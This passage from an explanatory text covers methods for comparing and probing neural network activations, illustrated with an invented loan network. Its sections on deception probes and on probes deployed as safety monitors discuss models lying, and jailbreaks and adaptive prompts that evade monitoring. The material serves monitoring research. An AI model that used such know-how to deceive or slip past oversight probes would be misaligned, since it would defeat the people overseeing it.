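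Similarity also didn't track performance, since some groups of networks made equally accurate predictions but differed in how similar their members were. Two lenders could therefore train the same kind of network on noisy repayment records and get different internal representations, without either network being worse. To judge whether a low similarity score is unusual, an auditor needs to know how similar one lender's networks are to each other when the lender retrains on fresh samples.

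### Predicting in both directions

Much of the evidence that image networks resemble the brain comes from regressions that predict the firing of neurons from a network's units, but not the reverse. Testing only one direction can mislead. In the loan example, the loan layer predicts the income-only network perfectly, but the income-only network predicts only unit 1 of the loan layer and none of the variation in units 2 and 3. Testing only the first direction would not reveal those extra units.

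In *Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains* (Nature Machine Intelligence, March 2026), Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University tested whether recorded neurons can predict the units of neural networks as well as the networks predict the neurons. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of subjects such as bears, faces and chairs, plus 300 altered versions, including outlines and drawings. SciTechDaily reports that the networks predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units less well. WAM's *Study finds AI processes visual information differently from human brain* (2026) describes the neurons as "much less effective" at predicting the units.

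Recorded neurons are few and noisy, but this is unlikely to explain all of the imbalance, which didn't appear when the researchers predicted one brain's neurons from another's. The network units that matched the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour than those that didn't. Kar concludes that the networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies that the brain may not use. The result is compatible with that conclusion, but regression can't show whether the unmatched units affect the networks' answers. They may have no effect, like district in the first loan network.

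Researchers also have to choose how flexible the regression should be, because a flexible mapping can make very different systems look alike. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) proposes finding the strictest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses accurately from another's, then using it to predict brain responses from the model's and the model's from the brain's. By this test, a good model would be indistinguishable from another animal. For artificial networks, retrained copies of one model could take the place of the animals.

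### Using similarity to detect a shared algorithm

All these measures compare what networks represent, but two networks with similar representations can still compute different things. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to use similarity to determine whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm, without first describing that algorithm.

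One method for testing whether two models share an algorithm makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Any explanation of the original should fit the variants equally well. The method then checks whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, each outcome should occur about half the time, and the score, called congruity, is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, congruity is 0.

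They first tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also detected partial similarity.

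Next they tested language models on a task in which the model must name the person who receives something. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and they couldn't explain why. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one.

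Sun and Toneva also prove that models sharing an interpretation can't have very different representations, and that models with similar representations can't have very different interpretations. The second bound weakens as the interpretation becomes more general, because a vague description such as "it sorts the list" fits many different networks. Both bounds assume that simple linear maps connect each layer to the model's output. With this method, researchers don't have to explain a circuit, but they must still find it, because they need to know which components matter for the task before altering the others.

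### Checking what fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning is an easier case than comparing unrelated models, because both versions start from the same weights and their units usually still correspond.

1. Choose one set of inputs that the fine-tuning was meant to affect and another that it should have left alone. Record both versions of the model at the same layers and token positions, and compare their outputs.
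2. Subtract each input's old activations from its new ones, unit by unit. Look for a change common to all inputs, because centring hides it. If fine-tuning added 3 to unit 1 for every loan application, CKA would still be 1, but the decisions could all change.
3. Compute debiased CKA between the old and new versions of each layer, separately for the two sets of inputs, and bootstrap over the inputs. If a score is low, list the inputs that moved most. Moving a small group of inputs can lower CKA sharply without changing what the network does.
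4. Shuffle the inputs of one version to find the score for unrelated layers. Then fine-tune another copy for the same number of steps on unrelated data, and repeat the comparison. A layer that changes as much in this control hasn't changed because of what the new data taught it.
5. Fit the old and new RDMs with the same hypotheses. If the lender's retraining silenced unit 2, the weights for income, district and their interaction would go from 16, 4 and 1 to 16, 0 and 1, exposing the loss that a CKA of 0.97 conceals.
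6. Predict each unit of the old layer from the new layer, and each unit of the new layer from the old, on held-out inputs. Old units that the new layer can't predict point to information that has been lost or is no longer linearly readable. New units that the old layer can't predict point to information that has appeared or become easier to read.
7. Report the results by layer and by property, with the number of inputs and the control scores. "District no longer affects the distances in this layer" is a claim that someone else can check, and "the models are 97% similar" is not.

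## Testing what information can be read from the activations

An auditor can test whether a layer carries an applicant's district by training a decoder, a simple classifier that predicts the district from the activations. Neuroscientists also use decoders on brain scans. In 2005, Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong scanned people looking at striped patterns and used a decoder to identify, from activity in the visual cortex, which of eight orientations the stripes had. Each voxel responded only slightly more to some orientations than to others, so the decoder combined the responses of many voxels.

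Researchers who study artificial networks usually call a decoder a probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares linear probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading inside the network without changing it.

### Fitting a decoder

A linear decoder multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the products and a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

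A positive score means one answer, such as "district A", and a negative score means the other. Training and testing the decoder takes five steps.

1. Label the inputs with the property to be detected. "The model was told to lie" and "the model lied" are different labels and can give different decoders.
2. Split the inputs into training, validation and test sets, with near-copies on the same side of each split.
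3. Fit the weights on the training set. Logistic regression turns each score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and makes the correct labels as probable as it can. A regularised decoder also pays a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages it from fitting the quirks of a few examples. Choose λ on the validation set.
4. Test the decoder on the held-out test set. Many studies report the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect decoder gives 1, while 0 means that the decoder has the order exactly backwards.
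5. Test it again on a different kind of input, such as longer texts or another style of writing.

The invented loan network shows why step 4 is necessary. The activations in its new layer are (2, 1, 0.5) for application a, (2, −1, −0.5) for b, (−2, 1, −0.5) for c and (−2, −1, 0.5) for d. Unit 2 separates the districts, so a decoder trained on all four applications is 100% accurate. But if the auditor labels the applications by tossing a coin, and only a comes up heads, a decoder can still be 100% accurate. The score 0.25 × unit 1 + 0.5 × unit 2 + unit 3 − 0.5 is 1 for a and −1 for the others. If four points in three dimensions don't all lie in one plane, a plane can separate them under any of the 16 possible labellings. The same is true of up to 4,001 inputs in a layer of 4,000 units.

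Suppose she trains on three applications and tests on the fourth, holding out each in turn. She uses the plane that leaves the widest gap between the two groups, which logistic regression approaches as the penalty shrinks to zero. The decoder gets both income and district right for all four held-out applications. If the coin lands heads for a and d and tails for b and c, the decoder gets all four wrong. The layer still contains the information, because unit 3 separates those two groups exactly, but three examples are too few for the decoder to find it.

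### Control tasks

Testing on held-out inputs guards less well against memorization when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. For example, a part-of-speech decoder can memorize that "the" is a determiner and "dog" is a noun, and then do well on new sentences without reading any grammar from the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe could gain this way. They give every distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

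| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task but can memorize almost any labels, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may do better on the first layer because words are easier to recognize there.

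Researchers still disagree about what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random tags look nothing like language. A control task gives each word one fixed tag, so the best solution is to memorize the tags, whereas in real sentences a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a conflict between selectivity and other evidence. Its method, which reads out a property by prompting the model, reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that a model's activations can't contain information about random labels, which is false when each word determines its label and the activations identify the word.

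Researchers therefore have to assign the random labels according to whatever the decoder might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether activations from a written chain of reasoning will restore the correct answer when inserted into a run without written reasoning. Activations from early in the chain restore it more often, so a probe could score well by reading position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be reading something besides position.

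In a loan audit, the auditor could give each employer a random label and check how well the decoder predicts that label for new applicants from the same employers. If she instead gave each applicant a separate random label, no decoder could do better than guessing on new applicants, and she would learn nothing from the control.

A control task detects memorization but not confounds. If every high earner in the sample lived in district A, for example, a decoder for district could rely on income instead and still be highly selective. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

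### Concept directions

A linear decoder's weights define a direction in activation space, but there is a simpler way to get one. The analyst averages the activations of the inputs that have the property, averages those of the inputs that don't, and subtracts:

direction = mean(with the property) − mean(without it)

In the invented layer, the difference between the two means is (2, 0, 0) − (−2, 0, 0) = (4, 0, 0) for income and (0, 2, 0) for district. To use this direction as a decoder, the analyst measures how far along it each input's activations lie and sets the cut-off halfway between the two means.

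The two methods can give different directions when the groups are unbalanced. Suppose the auditor has eight applications, with three of the four high earners in district A and three of the four low earners in district B. The difference of means for income becomes (4, 1, 0), which includes some of the effect of district. A classifier fitted without a penalty still uses only unit 1, because that unit is enough to separate the incomes.

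A fitted classifier can instead mislead by giving a large weight to a unit that carries no information about the property on its own. Suppose that in another invented layer, unit 1 rises by 1 for high earners and by 3 for long applications, while unit 2 rises by 3 for long applications only. Suppose also that long applications are equally common in both income groups. Subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers income exactly, so the classifier gives unit 2 a large negative weight, while the difference of means gives it zero. The classifier's weights show how to read a property, while the difference of means shows how activity changes with it, so the difference of means is the more natural direction for steering. Both methods look for a straight line, so they can miss a property whose values lie along a curve.

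### Encoding models

An encoding model works in the opposite direction. It is the regression already compared with RSA, which predicts each unit's activation from the input's features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* lists encoding and decoding models together among the methods that neuroscience offers. The analyst fits it with a penalty on large weights and measures how much of each unit's variance it predicts on held-out inputs. In the invented layer, with 1 for high income or district A and −1 for low income or district B, the activations are:

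unit 1 = 2 × income
unit 2 = district
unit 3 = 0.5 × income × district

A model that includes only income and district predicts units 1 and 2 perfectly and unit 3 not at all. It accounts for 95% of the layer's variance, and the auditor can infer from the remaining 5% that her list is missing something. She could not learn this from a decoder for district, because it would be perfect whatever else the layer contained.

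An encoding model can miss a faint signal spread over many units because it explains each unit separately, whereas a decoder can add up the small contributions. Studies that predict brain scans from a language model's activations also use encoding models, with the activations as the features.

### Probes for deception

A deception probe is a decoder trained to tell a model's deceptive responses from its honest ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained such probes in 2025 on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and that the probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.999 on strategic deception held out from training.

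Other probes trained on instructions have generalized less well. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the two training examples in each pair had the same answer, and only the system prompt, the text that sets up the model's task, made one honest and the other deceptive. On new examples of this kind, three of the five probes had an AUROC of 1.000. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on another dataset, AI Liar, where the answers were again identical and the context determined which was deceptive. On Roleplaying, a dataset where the content of the answer was deceptive, the best probe scored 0.706, which means it ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a deceptive one in about 29% of pairs.

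The probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The paper suggests that model size may explain the gap, since earlier research found that larger models have clearer linear representations of truth, but comparing two separate studies can't establish whether it does.

A perfect score across topics may not show that a probe detects deception either. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using honest and false answers to 12 facts about one subject (geography, science or history), then tested it on the other two. The AUROC was 1.000 for every combination of training and test subjects. But the same template produced the lies in all three subjects, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognize the template. A stricter test would train on one format of deception and test on another.

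The confound between telling the truth and following instructions can invert a probe's predictions. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probes trained only on examples in which the model complied with a request for the truth had AUROCs near zero at the final layer when the model lied, whereas probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples reached 1.000. Both results held even for a model that, after training with rewards, answered falsely on every trial tested. The layer still contained information about the truth, but the first set of probes had learned a different signal.

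*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that probes trained in the standard way seemed to get worse as models grew. Training on additional writing styles made the probes more robust and removed this apparent effect. The average AUROC on unseen styles was then 0.979–0.983 for both the 4-billion-weight and the 27-billion-weight models.

A probe's AUROC doesn't determine how many false alarms the probe will raise in use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A developer therefore needs to know the probe's false-positive rate on ordinary traffic at the chosen threshold.

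### Probes in deployed systems

Probes are attractive for monitoring because the model already computes its activations, so the probe adds only a small calculation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to identify because they can closely resemble requests from people defending a system. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

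They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations with several turns. They then tested them on new examples of both, and also on long prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by an automated system, none of which had been in the training data. Long prompts caused particular trouble. A standard linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

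score = (1/n) × Σ (w · xⱼ)

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the list of activations at token j. Suppose ten tokens contain a harmful instruction and score 5 each, while every other token scores −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens, so the probe raises an alarm, but it is −0.99 in a prompt of 10,000 tokens, so the probe doesn't. Kramár and colleagues tried replacing the average with the highest score of any single token, and also with the highest average score over any ten consecutive tokens. These probes handled long prompts better, even though their training data contained none. Including long prompts would have raised the cost of training more than tenfold.

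Their best probes classified prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The headline error combines missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms weighted most heavily. Using the probe for clear cases and Flash for the remaining prompts, about 8% of the total, gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts to evade the probe.

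*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, in which a linear probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system refused 0.05% of queries. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the probe alone had a false-positive rate of about 5%, too high to refuse every exchange it flagged. The full system's rate was at most about 0.05%, since some of the refused queries may have been real attacks. The arrangement added 3.5% to the computation required, compared with 150% for a classifier that examined every exchange without the probe.

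### The J-space

A probe finds only the property its labels describe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced a way to read concepts from a layer without choosing them in advance. Most of the paper's results are for Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from global workspace theory. Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that the brain consists of many specialized processors, which work in parallel and mostly outside awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared workspace that many of the processors can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something in a language model that plays the role of this workspace. They make no claim about whether the model has experiences.

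Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates which words a pattern of activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one number at the model's final layer per tiny change in one activation at an earlier layer. The researchers average these tables over a thousand prompts and over many positions in each:

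J = average of (∂ final activations / ∂ earlier activations)

The averaging removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying J by the weights that turn the final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. To read a layer, an analyst ranks the tokens by how strongly the layer's activity points along their directions. The same ranking can also describe a concept direction in words. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) does this by listing the tokens that score highest and lowest for the direction.

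The J-space is the set of patterns formed by combining a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer. Its contents are meaningful only from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

In several experiments, researchers swapped one J-lens direction for another to see whether the model's answer changed. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

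To test whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the layer, the researchers computed a concept direction for each hidden step by subtracting means, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside typically accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping it gave the intended answer in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping the part outside. When the researchers held the relevant J-space activity fixed, swapping the part outside gave the intended answer in 6% of questions.

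An experiment with Spanish text shows that a model may not use information that can be read from its activations. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was naming the language of a passage, naming an author who wrote in that language, continuing the passage or checking it for a change of language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answers in the first two tasks, for example from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence.

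The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. Performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments was almost unaffected, but accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell to near zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Anthropic's claim in its summary that the model "lost its higher-order cognitive functions" is too strong, because the model's performance on mathematics problems held up much better when it could write out the steps.

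*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three invited responses published by Anthropic. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the finding a landmark but say that some features of the brain's workspace are missing or not yet fully demonstrated. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which is called ignition, and loops of activity keep it there. Later experiments with ambiguous inputs found a sharp switch between interpretations in the middle layers, but a language model has no such loops within a single pass. Twenty-five active directions also seems high compared with the three or four items that people can hold in mind, though many overlap, and further analysis suggested about six distinct ideas.

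Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two co-authors question whether "broadcast" means the same thing in a language model as in the original theory. In that theory, the workspace connects separate modules, and Gurnee and colleagues don't show that a language model has such modules. Butlin and his co-authors find the case for a workspace inconclusive and remain highly uncertain whether such a model is conscious.

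Neel Nanda is persuaded that models have a working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives partial access to it. He and two junior researchers reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, although some effects were weak. Their poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which he says could be because they made mistakes or because the model is weaker. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step. The directions for "France" and "Paris", for example, may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues had tested for this on Sonnet 4.5 and found that swapping the step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer.

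The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than an older method, the logit lens, in all 11 layers tested. The logit lens applies the model's output weights directly to a middle layer, without the averaged Jacobian. The result barely changed when the number of sequences rose from 30 to 150, and Nanda's team used only 25 prompts, so too small a sample probably doesn't explain it. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than the other models, so the result may show only that the method doesn't work on every model.

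The lens also misses concepts that no single token expresses, and Nanda expects it to produce many false positives. He recommends it for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour, not for confirming them. For example, if "fake" appears in the lens's output while a model reads search results, an auditor could train a probe on labelled examples of genuine and fabricated results, then test whether it can distinguish new ones.

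## Measuring the shape of a concept's activity and its path over time

A decoder for income finds a plane between the activity for high earners and the activity for low earners. The plane doesn't show how widely each group's activity spreads or in how many directions, and both affect how easily the next layer can separate the groups. An analyst measures both by treating each group's activity as a cloud of points.

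### Why a category is a cloud

Photographs of the same dog from different angles produce different activations, so the dog occupies a region of activation space, not a single point. Researchers call this region a neural manifold. In mathematics a manifold is a smooth surface, but a limited number of photographs gives only scattered points from it. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, point out that even late stages of the brain's sensory systems still respond to variables such as an object's position. Recognition therefore can't depend on every view of a dog giving the same response. It is enough if a plane can separate the dog's region from the cat's.

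Whether a plane can separate the clouds depends on their radius, their dimension and their correlation with one another. In the invented loan network, the high earners are applications a, at (2, 1, 0.5), and b, at (2, −1, −0.5). The centre of their cloud is (2, 0, 0), and each lies 1.12 from it. Separability depends on a cloud's size relative to its centre's distance from the origin, so the radius is 1.12 divided by 2, or 0.56. The low earners' cloud has the same radius. Grouping the applications by district gives much larger clouds. The centre for district A is (0, 1, 0), which is 1 from the origin, and a and c each lie 2.06 from that centre, so the radius is 2.06.

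Each of these clouds has a dimension of 1, because two points always lie on a line, so their correlation is more informative. The line from b to a runs along (0, 2, 1) and the line from d to c runs along (0, 2, −1). The cosine similarity of these directions is 0.6, so district has partly the same effect for high and low earners, and a district decoder trained only on high earners would also work on low earners. It might fail if the two lines were perpendicular.

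For larger clouds, the usual measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal axes, then

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio equals the number of axes if they all have the same variance, and 1 if a single axis has all of it. The variances for the four loan applications together are 4, 1 and 0.25. Multiplying them all by four gives 16, 4 and 1 without changing the ratio, which is 21²/273, or about 1.6. The layer still carries three properties, but their variances are unequal. Scaling every unit to the same variance would raise the ratio to 3. The number of inputs also limits the ratio, so a recording of 100 inputs can't have one above 99, even if the layer has 4,000 units and uses them all.

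### How many categories a layer can keep apart

Manifold capacity combines these properties in one number. It is the largest number of categories per dimension for which a linear classifier can still separate two randomly assigned groups of categories. For example, one group might contain dogs, cars and teapots, and the other cats, trees and lamps.

The simplest case, in which every category is a single point, goes back to a counting rule by Thomas Cover. For P points in N dimensions, the number of groupings that a plane through the origin can separate is

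2 × [C(P − 1, 0) + C(P − 1, 1) + … + C(P − 1, N − 1)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For the four loan applications in three dimensions, the rule gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible groupings. The other two put all four applications in the same group, but the applications' activations add up to zero, so they can't all lie on one side of a plane through the origin. With six points in three dimensions, a plane can separate 32 of 64 groupings. The proportion is always half when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and in high-dimensional spaces it falls sharply around that ratio. In 1,000 dimensions, a plane can separate about 99% of the groupings of 1,900 points, but only 1–2% of the groupings of 2,100. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 points per dimension.

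Clouds have a lower capacity because the plane has to clear every point in them. Chung and colleagues worked out by how much. In the simplest version, each category is a ball of radius R and dimension D, with R measured relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Separating balls is roughly like separating their centres while keeping a safety margin k on either side of the plane:

k = R√D / √(1 + R²)

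1/capacity ≈ (1 + k²) × Φ(k) + k × φ(k)

Φ(k) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below k, and φ(k) is the height of its curve at k. A radius of zero correctly gives k = 0 and a capacity of 2. With 10 dimensions and a radius of 1, k² is 5 and the capacity is 1/6.00, or about 0.17. Halving the radius lowers k² to 2 and raises the capacity to 1/2.97, or about 0.34. The approximation is slightly low for a radius of 1. *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds* (2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that the exact capacity at that radius is 2/(D + 1), which is about 0.18 for 10 dimensions.

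| Radius of a 10-dimensional ball | Capacity | Categories in a layer of 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (single points) | 2 | 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | about 1,350 |
| 1 | 0.17 | about 670 |
| Unlimited | 0.095 | about 380 |

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) notes that capacity stays the same as long as R√D does, so a smaller radius (R) can offset a higher dimension (D). This holds best for small clouds. For example, a radius of 0.1 with 100 dimensions gives a capacity of 0.52, and a radius of 0.2 with 25 dimensions gives 0.53. Two layers can therefore have the same capacity with different radii and dimensions, so a report should give capacity, radius and dimension.

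Real clouds aren't balls, so Chung and colleagues define a radius and a dimension from the points that constrain the plane. This dimension depends on the cloud's size. In one example, a cloud extends equally far along 10 axes and a tenth as far along another 190. When the cloud is small, its dimension is about 14, because the short axes hardly matter. As it grows, the dimension approaches 200. An analyst who discarded the short axes before computing the dimension would overestimate the capacity of a layer with large clouds.

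The formula also assumes that the clouds lie in random positions. In a real layer, dogs and wolves are probably near each other, so a grouping that puts them on opposite sides is harder to separate than the formula predicts. But few practical tasks require arbitrary groupings. Monitoring for one kind of request among many is easier, unless the clouds are large enough to cancel the advantage.

### Separability while a model reasons

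Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used capacity to follow a model as it wrote out its reasoning. They gave Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, an open model, 256 nested logical expressions with 31 operations each. A shorter expression of the same kind is ((True and False) or (True xor True)). The model solved the operations one at a time in a fixed order. Its final answer was right 99.2% of the time, compared with 59% when it had to answer immediately.

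For each operation, the researchers split the 256 recordings by whether the operation's correct answer was true or false. They then calculated the average number of random dimensions needed for a plane to separate the two groups, and divided 2 by that number to get the capacity. This version uses the actual labels instead of random groupings and doesn't require training a classifier.

The loan network shows how capacity differs from a decoder's accuracy. A decoder can use whichever direction works best, so income, district and their interaction can all be decoded equally well. Projecting the activity onto a random line through the origin puts high earners on one side of zero and low earners on the other 57% of the time. It separates the districts 18% of the time and the two interaction groups 4% of the time. A property that accounts for little of the variance can therefore be perfectly decodable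 and still have a low capacity.

In layer 20 of Ministral, the capacity for an operation peaked just before the model wrote the answer, then fell almost to chance level. It rose again, though less, when the model needed that answer for a later operation. Linear decoders could still read the answer with over 90% accuracy while the model solved the next two operations. Chun and colleagues therefore distinguish between retaining information and having it ready for use. An auditor who relied on a decoder could not tell whether the answer was ready for use, while one who relied on capacity might wrongly conclude that the model had lost it.

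The researchers told the model to write asterisks in place of the part of its reasoning where it repeats the earlier answers, and the peaks remained. This is evidence against a simpler explanation of the second peak, that the model was about to write those answers down again. The test changed only the prompt, not the activations directly, so it doesn't show whether flattening the peaks would cause the model to make mistakes.

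The researchers found the same pattern on a task close to the loan example. Ministral read a paragraph about an applicant's age, income, credit score and savings, compared each with a threshold and combined the results. It got all 256 cases right. The pattern also appeared when Ministral reasoned in its own words, although its accuracy fell to 83.2%. Two other models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20b, showed the pattern on the logic task, but gpt-oss-20b got only 78.1% of the final answers right. All of these tasks have a fixed structure that the researchers knew in advance. It is still unknown whether the pattern appears in much larger models, or when a model writes a program or proves a theorem.

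### How context moves a concept

A word's cloud of activations comes from the different contexts in which the word appears. If each context moved every word's activations in the same way, one direction would be enough to describe the change. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, using 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They recorded activations for about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to, for example, the feelings a word evokes, then subtracted one set from the other.

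The first principal component of the shifts explained only 7–15% of their variance, so no single direction dominated. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These correlations were consistent but weak to moderate, mostly between −0.2 and −0.4.

Words that moved alike in one model also tended to move alike in others. To predict how an unseen word moves in Llama, Hu and colleagues found the words that move most like it in Qwen and averaged those words' shifts in Llama, giving more weight to the closest matches. The predictions were clearly better than those made with shuffled weights. The words' positions were also similar across models, with debiased CKA above 0.7 at most depths for most pairs. This similarity was higher than with older word lists based only on which words occur together, and it dropped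 when the researchers scrambled the contexts.

A steering direction computed from a few words is an average that may fit other words badly. The pattern shared across models is weaker evidence that there is one natural way to represent concepts, because the models learned from overlapping kinds of text and all the test words were English. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had shifts more like those of the largest Qwen model (a correlation of 0.78), but better training data could explain both the higher scores and the similarity.

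### Quantities that lie on a curve

Some properties, such as age or length, have many ordered values. A linear decoder can predict these values accurately even when the model doesn't arrange them along a straight line. Suppose a layer has two units and receives five income bands, numbered −2 to 2. Unit 1 copies the number and unit 2 squares it, which gives (−2, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4). A linear decoder that reads unit 1 predicts the band perfectly, but the points lie on a curve. The midpoint between the lowest and highest bands is (0, 4), which matches none of the five bands, while the middle band is at (0, 0).

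A point on this curve can only move forwards or backwards, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is 1. Its participation ratio is 1.9 because the curve bends and spreads almost equally along both units. A large gap between the two measures is a sign of curvature.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found such a curve in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku while studying how the model breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model has to start a new line. The model receives tokens rather than individual letters, so it has to compute the number of characters from them.

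A linear regression on the activations after the first layer predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve. Six principal components captured 95% of its variance. Ten features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder covered the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. These features resemble place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings.

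Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many of the layer's dimensions, while putting them all on one line would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps them distinguishable.

The shape also helps the model calculate how much space is left on the line. The model represents the line's width on a second curve, and some attention heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a certain offset. Each of these heads responds most strongly when a particular number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the remaining space. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plane can separate the words that fit from those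 that don't.

The researchers checked that the model uses this curve. Removing the curve's subspace from an early layer greatly worsened predictions only where a new line was due. Replacing the activations for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when they replaced only the part within the six dimensions.

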